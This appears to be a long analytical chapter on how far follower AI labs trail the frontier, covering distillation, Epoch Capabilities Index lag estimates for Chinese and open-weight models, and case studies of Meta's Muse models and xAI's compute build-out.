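A student learns to produce what its teacher already produces, so distillation alone can't supply an ability that the teacher lacks. Distillation also takes time. Suppose a leader releases a model one month after finishing it, and a follower needs one month to collect outputs and two months to train and test its student. The follower then reaches the teacher's level four months after the leader did, and the leader has spent those months on the next model. A follower can shorten the collection step. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But collection can't begin until the leader chooses to release the model.

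Leaders can also withhold their best models from the general public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. This defence is very effective, but it gives up most of the revenue the models could earn.

Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. At release, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some tests, including coding ones, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that did little except distil would probably get such results, but so would a lab that did good research with fewer chips.

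A follower that starts with distillation can still overtake the leaders later. It can distill coding skill from one teacher model and scientific reasoning from another, which might give it a broader model than either. It can then improve that model through its own reinforcement learning, but this stage is harder and depends on its own compute and research.

### When everyone can use the shortcut

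Epoch AI objects that a shortcut doesn't close the gap if it helps both sides equally. If a training method doubles what each chip achieves, a lab with ten times the chips is still ten times ahead. Epoch AI adds that leaders can also copy followers, especially when followers publish their models, and that researchers move in both directions.

The objection is right about tricks that multiply what compute can do, but not about catching up on existing know-how, because a lab gains nothing from learning what it already knows. Suppose the leader has 100 units of know-how and the follower has 40, of which 5 are new to the leader. If 60% of what each side lacks leaks to it, the follower gains 39 of the 65 units it lacks and reaches 79, while the leader gains 3 of the 5 it lacks and reaches 103. The gap falls from 60 to 24, even though both had the same access to each other's work.

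Distillation also helps followers more than leaders, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model. Epoch AI accepts this, and thinks distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it. If distillation cut the compute needed for all of a lab's work fourfold, the gap would still be 2.5-fold. Epoch AI therefore doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier.

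That conclusion matters less for a latecomer with a rich parent. Meta and SpaceX can buy chips on the leaders' scale, and mostly lack the know-how that hiring and copying can transfer. Distillation is less open to them than it looks, because the leading labs' terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, and an American company is easier to sue than a Chinese one. They can legally train on the outputs of some models with public weights. According to Tom's Hardware, the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But those models are some way behind the frontier, so models trained on their outputs start further back.

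A shortcut also gives a latecomer little advantage over other latecomers. If Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all learn from the same teacher model, they are likely to build similar models and compete away much of the profit, as Barney predicted for any resource that every bidder values alike. A follower will need something the others can't copy from the same source to get ahead of them.

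## How many months behind the followers are

Hiring, copying and distillation keep many labs fairly close behind the leaders, and researchers usually measure the distance in months. A follower's lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. If a lab releases a model in July that is as capable as the best model of the previous February, its lag is five months. The lab may need more or less time than that to match the leaders' July models, depending on how fast both sides move from then on.

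### From a score to a date

Measuring a lag requires one scale that covers old and new models. A single test won't do, because the best models eventually get nearly every question right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, using a method that the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The method gives each benchmark a difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the capability number for each model that best predicts its scores. Exam boards use similar statistics to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

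Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points per year until OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points per year afterwards. Earlier estimates of the recent pace were closer to 15. At 14 points per year, the frontier rises about 1.2 points a month.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier stood at 163.4 that day, so the gap was about 6 points, or five months. Comparing K3 with actual releases gives a similar lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, since it scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, the leading model of early February, and lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, which took the lead in early March. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the trend line means a lag of three to seven months, so a one-month difference between two labs means very little.

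The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. At the older pace of 6 points a year, K3's gap would have equaled a year.

### Open models and Chinese models

Epoch AI has published separate figures for the lag of Chinese models and of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two groups overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

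In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months, or 8 points. The method favors the followers because it counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months. At 1.2 points a month, an 8-point gap is nearly seven months.

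Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model passed it. Epoch AI calculated these figures around the start of 2026, before any Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

Its later scores make it possible to extend the record. This table shows how long each leading model waited for a Chinese model to score higher:

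| Leading model | Released | First Chinese model to score higher | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | 4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7 |
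| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | More than 5 |

The followers have mostly been four to nine months behind, with no clear trend. The Chinese labs were slightly closer to the frontier with R1 in January 2025 than with Kimi K3 in July 2026, although K3 looked like a breakthrough.

In cybersecurity the gap is similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 result in which the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That summer, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was larger on longer tasks. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier model GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model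 on short tasks. On simulated attacks against a whole network, which take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a Claude model that was nearly seven months old.

### One lab at a time

A national average hides large differences between labs. The table's middle columns show each lab's smallest and largest lag behind the trend line up to February 2026. The last column applies the same method to Epoch AI's scores and trend line for 13 August 2026.

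| Lab | Smallest lag in months | Largest lag in months | Lag in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) | 2.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.6 ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) | 6.2 |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) | 7.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) | 7.9 |
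| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) | 6.8 |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) | 18.6 |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) | 7.9 |

Google's best and worst lags both date from May 2024, because one release took it from seven months behind to slightly ahead. Between releases, a lab's best score stays the same while the trend line keeps rising, so the lab appears to fall another month behind each month. Its researchers may still be making progress that outsiders can't measure.

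Labs that release often look closer to the frontier when lag is averaged over time. If each of a lab's models is three months behind on the day it comes out, and the lab releases one every six months, its lag climbs from three months to nine before each new release and averages six. A lab of the same ability that releases every two months would average four.

Even Anthropic and OpenAI were behind the line in August, because no model had set a new record since Claude Fable 5 in June. A lab's lag behind the best released model is about 1.7 months shorter than its lag behind the line. Google's lag was about the same as Moonshot's, but Google had released only its smaller Flash models since February. It had reached first place by November, so its lag was mostly due to release timing, whereas Mistral had been more than a year behind for a long time.

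### Why the true gap may be longer

Most of the known biases in these figures make the followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match each score first reached by a closed model. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

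The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) largely avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro itself and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's results. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested two months. On graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90%, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. The gap was much wider on tests whose questions DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen. V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, against 79% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

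CAISI's overall ratings were 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 800 for V4, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 about as capable as GPT-5, and Epoch AI's ECI scores for the two are also close, at 149.2 for V4 and 150 for GPT-5. So tuning doesn't badly distort the ECI in this case, though the index relies heavily on public tests.

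Z.ai also rated its model more favourably than CAISI did, placing GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench against 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

The estimated gap depends even more on the choice of index than on the choice of tests within it. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with about five on the ECI. At the time, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well. The ECI gives more weight to how difficult each benchmark is, and K3 trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. If trends continued,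 Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. A customer who wants a coding assistant may care more about the Artificial Analysis result, but the ECI seems a better guide to whether a lab has caught up in general.

Leaders also keep finished models to themselves for a while. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 2026, but the company didn't announce it until April. The opening post of the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap at under two months by comparing Kimi K2.6, released in April, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A reply argued that the true gap was about six months because of Mythos.

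This reply confuses the followers' lag with the distance they still have to go. Kimi K2.6 was much weaker than Mythos, so the existence of Mythos doesn't show when Anthropic first had a model as capable as K2.6, which is what the lag measures. On the remaining distance, scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI and that Moonshot would reach that level in late December 2026, more than eight months after the April announcement. Delays before release do shorten the measured lag, though. If leaders hold their finished models for two months and followers hold theirs for two weeks, every lag based on release dates is about six weeks too short. That difference in delays may have grown in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some American labs slowed their releases over security risks while Chinese labs did not.

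Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it didn't adapt its test setup to them. For general ability in mid-2026, I put the best Chinese labs about five to eight months behind.

 

### Followers short of chips

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese labs can buy. According to DW, Chinese firms have responded by concentrating on open models built on "good enough" technology. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though its GPT-5 figure is speculative. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months later. Having fewer chips seems to have delayed DeepSeek without stopping it, perhaps because methods improved and spread in the meantime.

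In 2023 DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work. By July 2026 the company had raised billions of dollars, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 model was about two months behind the frontier in January 2025, but V4 Pro was about nine months behind when it came out in April 2026. An August update cut the lag to about eight months.

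Moonshot, also founded in 2023, raised more than $1 billion in early 2024, mostly from Alibaba. Its Kimi K2 was about seven months behind the frontier in July 2025, and K3 was about five months behind a year later. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot charged much less for K3 than the American labs charged for competing models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 was well behind the newest frontier models in cybersecurity, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was still 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in October.

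Z.ai, which Tsinghua University researchers founded in 2019, has managed with far less revenue. CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million, roughly what Anthropic took in every 28 hours in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's market value was $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and $65 billion by July.

Mistral, a French lab founded in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. It has much less money than the American leaders, so it can buy far fewer chips. Its score rose by only 7 points between Medium 3 in May 2025 and Medium 3.5 in April 2026, half the frontier's pace, which left it 15 months behind. Mistral released a larger model, Large 4, in October 2026. Lack of compute can't fully explain its position, because the Chinese labs are much closer to the frontier despite the export controls.

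### Followers with plenty of chips

Amazon and Microsoft run two of the world's largest cloud businesses, so neither is short of compute the way Mistral is. Amazon's Nova Pro, launched in December 2024, scored 123.9 on the ECI, lower than the original GPT-4 from 21 months earlier. Amazon's newest model, Ergo, came out in December 2026 and is still behind the leaders.

Microsoft paid about $650 million in 2024 in a deal that brought it most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. In August 2025 it previewed MAI-1, which it had trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's scores to mid-August 2026 include no MAI model, so Microsoft's lag can't be measured on this scale. Its best entry is Phi-4, a small model from 2024.

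Amazon and Microsoft have less to gain from catching up because they profit when the leaders succeed. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and both sell computing capacity to the leading labs. In Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky's model, a follower with less to gain takes longer even if it could go faster. The two companies' slow progress is therefore weak evidence that money can't buy a place at the frontier.

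### Labs founded by well-known researchers

Investors have also put billions of dollars into new companies led by famous researchers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and soon raised more than $1 billion, but Epoch AI's list includes no model from it. Some of the others don't aim at general-purpose models. Periodic Labs, led by former OpenAI researcher William Fedus, works on AI for science, and Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus works on manufacturing. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* argued in November 2025 that such companies would struggle to pay for compute, since training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

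Thinking Machines is the best test so far of whether a latecomer can buy its way to the frontier. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and raised $2 billion for the new company in 2025. Its first general models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, came out in July 2026, about 22 months after she left OpenAI, and were 11 to 12 months behind the frontier. They were closer to it than Mistral's models but further behind than the Chinese labs' models.

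Anthropic was once a follower. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and its Claude 3 Opus took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4 in February 2024, according to Epoch AI. A new lab can therefore reach the frontier in about three years. But several of Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 together, so the team already knew how to train large models. The company also started when a frontier model cost far less to train.

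## Meta's attempt to buy its way back, 2025 to 2026

Meta already had AI experience in 2025, having run a research lab since 2013. Llama 3.1 was about five months behind the frontier when it came out in July 2024, and Llama 4 was roughly nine months behind when it came out in April 2025. Epoch AI estimated that Meta was 19.5 months behind by February 2026, but about ten of those months had passed since Llama 4 with no new model from Meta.

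Llama 4 was poorly received. Some critics alleged that Meta had trained it on the questions used to test it. A Meta AI executive who has since left said this was "simply not true", according to Fortune (2026). Meta had announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but never released it. The company already had chips, researchers and billions of users, so a lack of resources can't explain the failure.

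### What $14.3 billion bought

CNET's *Meta Unveils New AI Model Developed by Costly, New Superintelligence Labs* recounts that Meta invested $14.3 billion in the start-up Scale AI in June 2025, and that Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to run its AI work. Scale paid people to label and write training data for AI companies. The deal gave Meta a source of data and a manager who knew the industry, but no team that had trained a frontier model. Scale also lost some of the business Meta had paid for, because its customers Google and OpenAI moved work elsewhere once a competitor owned nearly half of the company.

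Meta tried to hire people who had trained frontier models away from its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June that Meta was offering some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. According to The Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, turned down a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate, and Tulloch joined the company in October.

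Barney's theory predicts these prices, since few people have trained a frontier model and the labs know who they are. Meta would probably have paid a lot for these people even if it had been moving slowly, so the pay packages alone are poor evidence of time compression diseconomies.

Meta split its AI staff into two groups in May 2025, gathered them into a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June, and divided that unit into four in August. The Information counted this as the fourth overhaul in six months. At least two recruits went back to OpenAI after less than a month. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the unit but spared the new group around Wang, and in November Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research lab in 2013, announced that he was leaving. A team's routines rarely survive even one reorganisation, so Meta was probably losing that asset stock while it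 paid record prices for research talent.

### Nine months without a model

Meta dates its overhaul from August 2025. Its research blog describes "rebuilding our stack from first principles", where the stack is the software and methods Meta uses to train models. The first result, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 after nine months of work, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team*.

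Meta claimed that its new pre-training methods matched Llama 4 Maverick, the best Llama 4 model it had released, with less than a tenth of the compute. At the average rate of algorithmic progress that Tadepalli calculated, a tenfold saving takes about two and a half years, but Meta achieved it in one. It seems more likely that Llama 4 had used its compute poorly, and that much of the saving came from methods the new hires already knew, than that Meta's researchers were exceptionally productive. If so, hiring transferred know-how quickly.

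Muse Spark was a respectable model, but a Meta executive told Axios that it didn't set a new state of the art, and the company acknowledged a gap in coding. *Life After Llama* reports that it led on some health and image tests but fell short on coding and on agent tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself. Meta presented the model mainly as proof that the redesigned system would improve as it grew.

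Meta then released new versions quickly, with Muse Spark 1.1 in July, 1.2 in August and 1.3 on 2 September. We'd expect nine months with nothing to show, followed by a release almost every month, if the rebuilding had a minimum duration that Meta's money couldn't shorten much. We'd also expect this pattern from four reorganisations in a row, and nobody outside Meta can distinguish the two explanations.

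### One model, three scores

Artificial Analysis tested each release, but it revised its index several times in 2026, so the launch scores aren't directly comparable. Muse Spark scored 52 in April, behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) changed several tests and gave agent tasks more weight. Muse Spark was weak at those tasks, and its score fell to 43 on the revised index. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 three months after the first release, an eight-point improvement on the same index, though comparing the launch scores would show a one-point decline.

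Muse Spark 1.3 is an even clearer warning. It scored 62 at launch, 48 after a revision later in September, and 37 on the version in use since late October. The model itself hadn't changed. What can be compared is the distance between Meta and the leader on the same version at about the same time:

| When, in 2026 | Meta's best model | Score | Leader | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 |
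| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 4 |
| Later in September (v4.3) | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 5 |
| 12 October (v4.3) | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 |
| 27 October (v5) | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 8 or more |
| November (v5) | Muse Wonder Full | 50 at most | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 15 or more |

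Some of the gains in Meta's total scores over the summer came from narrow improvements. On a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 4 to 18 almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark 1.2 gained four more points the same way, while its accuracy fell from 41% to 38%. Declining to guess is useful, but it doesn't mean the model knows more. The largest contribution to Muse Spark 1.3's higher total score came from a simulation of customer service at a bank, where Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 35% to 52% in a month.

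Meta's progress on office work was more convincing. Artificial Analysis gives models professional tasks, compares their results in pairs, and rates the models much as chess players are rated. Muse Spark 1.1 was rated 1371 in July, and Muse Spark 1.2 was rated 1631 in August, which put it fifth. Claude Opus 5 led with 1852. By the usual chess formula, Muse Spark 1.2 would win about one in five comparisons with Claude Opus 5.

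### Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. It trained them at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and built them on larger base models than it had used for Muse Spark. A base model is the network after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

Meta's researchers also tried to measure what the larger base had added. They plotted each model's score on the kinds of tasks they had trained it for against its score on tasks they hadn't targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend from Muse Spark 1.3 predicted. Meta's explanation is that reinforcement learning carries over to new problems better when the base model is stronger. The experiment is Meta's own and compares only two models, but if the explanation is right, the extra compute improved the model on a wider range of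 tasks than tuning alone could have.

Muse Wonder Full put Meta second on the Artificial Analysis index at launch. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models* reported that it scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* confirms its score of 58. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only in September, so by this measure Meta was a few weeks behind the frontier.

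Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 5. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. GPT-6 Astra scored 57. It had trailed Meta's model by three points on the old index and now led it by at least seven, although neither model had changed.

The new index gives much more weight to coding and science, and 60% of it now rests on tests whose questions or answers are private. Either change could explain Meta's fall. If Meta had tuned its models to well-known public tests, deliberately or not, their scores would drop on private ones, but they would also drop if the models were simply weaker at coding. Version 5 also spreads models further apart. The best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, so an 8-point gap means less than it did on the old index. The wider spread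 does less to explain Meta's fall in ranking. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests in the new index, on reading professional documents, which counts for 5% of the total.

### What it cost

Meta's capital spending was $72.22 billion in 2025. For 2026 it first planned $115 billion to $135 billion, according to DIGIT, and by October it expected $135 billion to $145 billion. In the third quarter, Meta spent $34.91 billion on buildings and equipment, more than twice the price of the Scale deal (Meta, 2026). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this was nearly double the figure for a year earlier. After this spending, Meta's free cash flow for the quarter was about negative $2.1 billion.

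None of these totals measures what Meta spent on catching up, because its chips also choose the posts and advertisements that 3.64 billion people see every day. Meta would have bought many of those chips even if it hadn't wanted to lead in AI. It doesn't publish what it spent on Muse, so any estimate of the cost of speed is speculative. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.9, and Meta took half as long as a leisurely programme would have, between 7% and 50% of its spending on Muse was the extra cost of moving faster.

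### Did money buy the time?

Muse Wonder came sixteen months after the Scale deal. In an interview quoted in Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, credited the result to "a large amount of compute and investment", along with rigorous scientific work. The sequence of events fits his account, since Meta hired people, bought chips, rebuilt its methods and trained larger models, then reached second place on a respected index.

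In Epoch AI's scores for August 2026, Meta was 7.9 months behind the frontier, about a month closer than Llama 4 had been at its release sixteen months earlier. Meta had therefore covered roughly seventeen months of the frontier's progress in sixteen. Those scores may not include its newest Muse Spark models, and Muse Wonder came later. Still, for most of the period Meta's money seems to have bought a pace close to the leaders' own, which keeps a latecomer from falling further behind but barely narrows the gap.

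Other labs also closed the gap on the Artificial Analysis index that summer, most of them with far less money than Meta. Artificial Analysis noted in July that SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai had all come within ten points of first place since early June. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was three points behind the leader when Muse Spark 1.1 was nine behind. Moonshot had been building up the same team and methods since 2023, whereas Meta had started over in 2025. That fits Dierickx and Cool's view that some assets have to be accumulated over time, though Moonshot probably also trained on Claude's outputs.

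Meta's case supports the weak claim, that going faster costs more, but does not prove it. Meta spent heavily and wasted a good deal. It abandoned Behemoth, reorganised repeatedly and lost some recruits within weeks of hiring them. But there is no slower Meta to compare it with, and the waste may have come from bad management rather than speed.

A company can also lose the know-how it buys. Albergotti (2026) reported on 9 September, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, that Tulloch is going after less than a year. Tulloch had put off the departure until Meta launched Muse, its AI assistant. That is a fairly orderly exit, and one person rarely decides a lab's fate. But a lab that relies on highly paid recruits can lose their know-how when rivals make better offers, and Meta has shown how large such offers can be.

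### Twelve years of earlier work

Meta could also draw on assets it had been accumulating since 2013. Its researchers created PyTorch, the software that most AI labs, including OpenAI, have used to build neural networks. Its engineers had kept 16,000 chips working together to train Llama 3 and had automated nearly all the repairs. Before the spending spree, it already had a very large stock of chips and long experience of building data centres. A start-up with the same budget in June 2025 would have had none of this and would have needed time to find people who could spend the money sensibly.

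Yet Meta had all these assets in April 2025 and still produced Llama 4, so they clearly weren't enough. By its own account, Meta then rebuilt its training methods from scratch, which suggests that it had stopped trusting that part of the stock. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of asset complement each other. A researcher from OpenAI is more useful at a company with a working cluster of 100,000 chips than at one still looking for a site, and the cluster is more useful with someone who knows what to run on it. If so, Meta was a favourable case for buying a way back. Its sixteen months may be close to the minimum for a company that already had most of the slower-growing stocks, so it may be a poor guide for companies without them.

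Meta's user base is the asset that rivals would find hardest to copy, but so far it has helped Meta's products more than its models. Billions of people chat and shop on Meta's apps, but few write code there, so Anthropic and OpenAI benefit much more than Meta from the feedback loop that seems to improve coding agents. This may be one reason Meta's models have stayed weakest at coding.

Wang appears to have chosen a way around the problem. He told Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, that Meta had focused on personal agents, which handle errands, bills and bookings, while others concentrated on coding agents. This resembles what Canon did to Xerox. If most people come to want an assistant that remembers their affairs, a lead in coding will matter less and Meta's place in people's daily lives will matter more. So far this is a plan, and the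 index tests mostly measure other things.

### Parity on an index, parity in use

Meta's own comparisons are mixed, which makes them more believable than if its model had won every test. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Muse Wonder Full scored 57.5, against 46.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. Both rivals beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. According to figures in Hindustan Times, it led clearly on legal work, led by 0.2 points on financial analysis, and trailed on health questions. Its most advertised win was on the Personal Superintelligence Index, where it scored 59.1 against 55.2 for Opus 5.5, but Meta designed that index itself to measure what it thinks a personal agent needs.

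Use by outsiders would be better evidence, but Meta has made it hard to collect. Muse Wonder Full, the model behind the headline scores, has no public API, so other companies cannot build it into their software. Only subscribers to Meta's coding tool can use it, on plans that reportedly cost $50 or $200 a month. Developers can call the smaller Muse Wonder, which costs the same per token as Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 52 at launch to Opus's 58, so developers choosing on price and score alone would have had little reason to switch.

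Consumers seem more interested. Meta told reporters that the Muse app was the most downloaded in both the Apple and Android stores in the United States, according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). A Fortune headline cites Zuckerberg as putting its users at more than 10 million, which is about 0.3% of the people who use Meta's apps every day. The app came out in September, a month before Muse Wonder, so its popularity is better evidence of Meta's reach and the appeal of personal agents than of the new model's appeal.

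Meta's rivals soon released better models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 four weeks after Muse Wonder, and by the end of November Meta also trailed OpenAI's and Google's newest models by ten points or more. Around that time Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks priced at $0.10 per million input tokens, as PYMNTS reported. Muse Wonder costs forty times as much, and Wang told Griffin that Meta was working on cheaper versions because it can't afford to serve the full model to billions of people. Wang also said larger models were on the way.

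Google was also overtaken within a month, so that alone doesn't mean Meta failed. But Google later released a model that topped the index, which Meta has yet to lead. Companies also use "frontier" loosely. Meta described Llama 3.1 as frontier-level in 2024, when it was about five months behind, yet its October results quoted Zuckerberg calling Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026).

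The strong claim, that no amount of money can buy a place at the frontier in time, has survived Meta's attempt but is weaker than it was in 2025. Meta had fallen far behind, yet it came within weeks of the best public models on one index, which should not have been possible if the leaders' know-how could only be built up very slowly. It was still well short on a harder index, and it drew on a decade of its own accumulated work to get that far. If Meta's larger models reach the top few places on version 5 and stay there through a couple of rounds of releases by the others, the strong claim will be very hard to defend, at least for companies that start with as much as Meta did.

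## xAI and SpaceX, 2023 to 2026

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with money but none of the assets that Meta had accumulated over a decade. It released its first model, Grok-1, that November. If money alone can put a newcomer at the frontier, we'd expect to see it at xAI.

### From a factory shell to Grok 4

xAI got its compute remarkably quickly. It put its first large data centre, Colossus, inside an existing factory in Memphis, and brought the first cluster online in 122 days, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the rocket company's stock market listing. That cluster had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as Fortune (2024) reported. NVIDIA, which worked on the project with xAI, counted 19 days from the arrival of the first rack of equipment to the start of training. The first cluster at a second site, Colossus II, took 91 days.

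SpaceX compared these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre. That benchmark is for an empty site, so the comparison overstates xAI's advantage. In November 2026 Musk gave a more modest figure of eight or nine months per data centre, against two and a half years for competitors, according to Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*. The gap is still large. Most firms in the oil and gas projects that Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida studied could have finished sooner and saved money, which suggests that xAI's competitors may also be building more slowly than they need to.

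xAI's models also improved quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, they were almost a year behind the frontier in April 2025 and only one month behind in July, when xAI released Grok 4. SpaceX told investors that no other leading developer had reported reaching the frontier in scientific reasoning so soon after its first model. It measured this with a single public test, GPQA, and public tests tend to make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. The one-month lag is also within the index's margin of error. But even if Grok 4 was three or four months behind, a two-year-old company had come closer to the leaders than Meta had with Llama 3.1, so the strong claim looked very weak that summer.

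### Idle chips and departing founders

xAI then fell behind again. By June 2026 it still had no fifth major version of Grok, and in August Epoch AI's scores put it 7.1 months behind. It had covered about seven months of the frontier's progress in thirteen, roughly half the leaders' pace.

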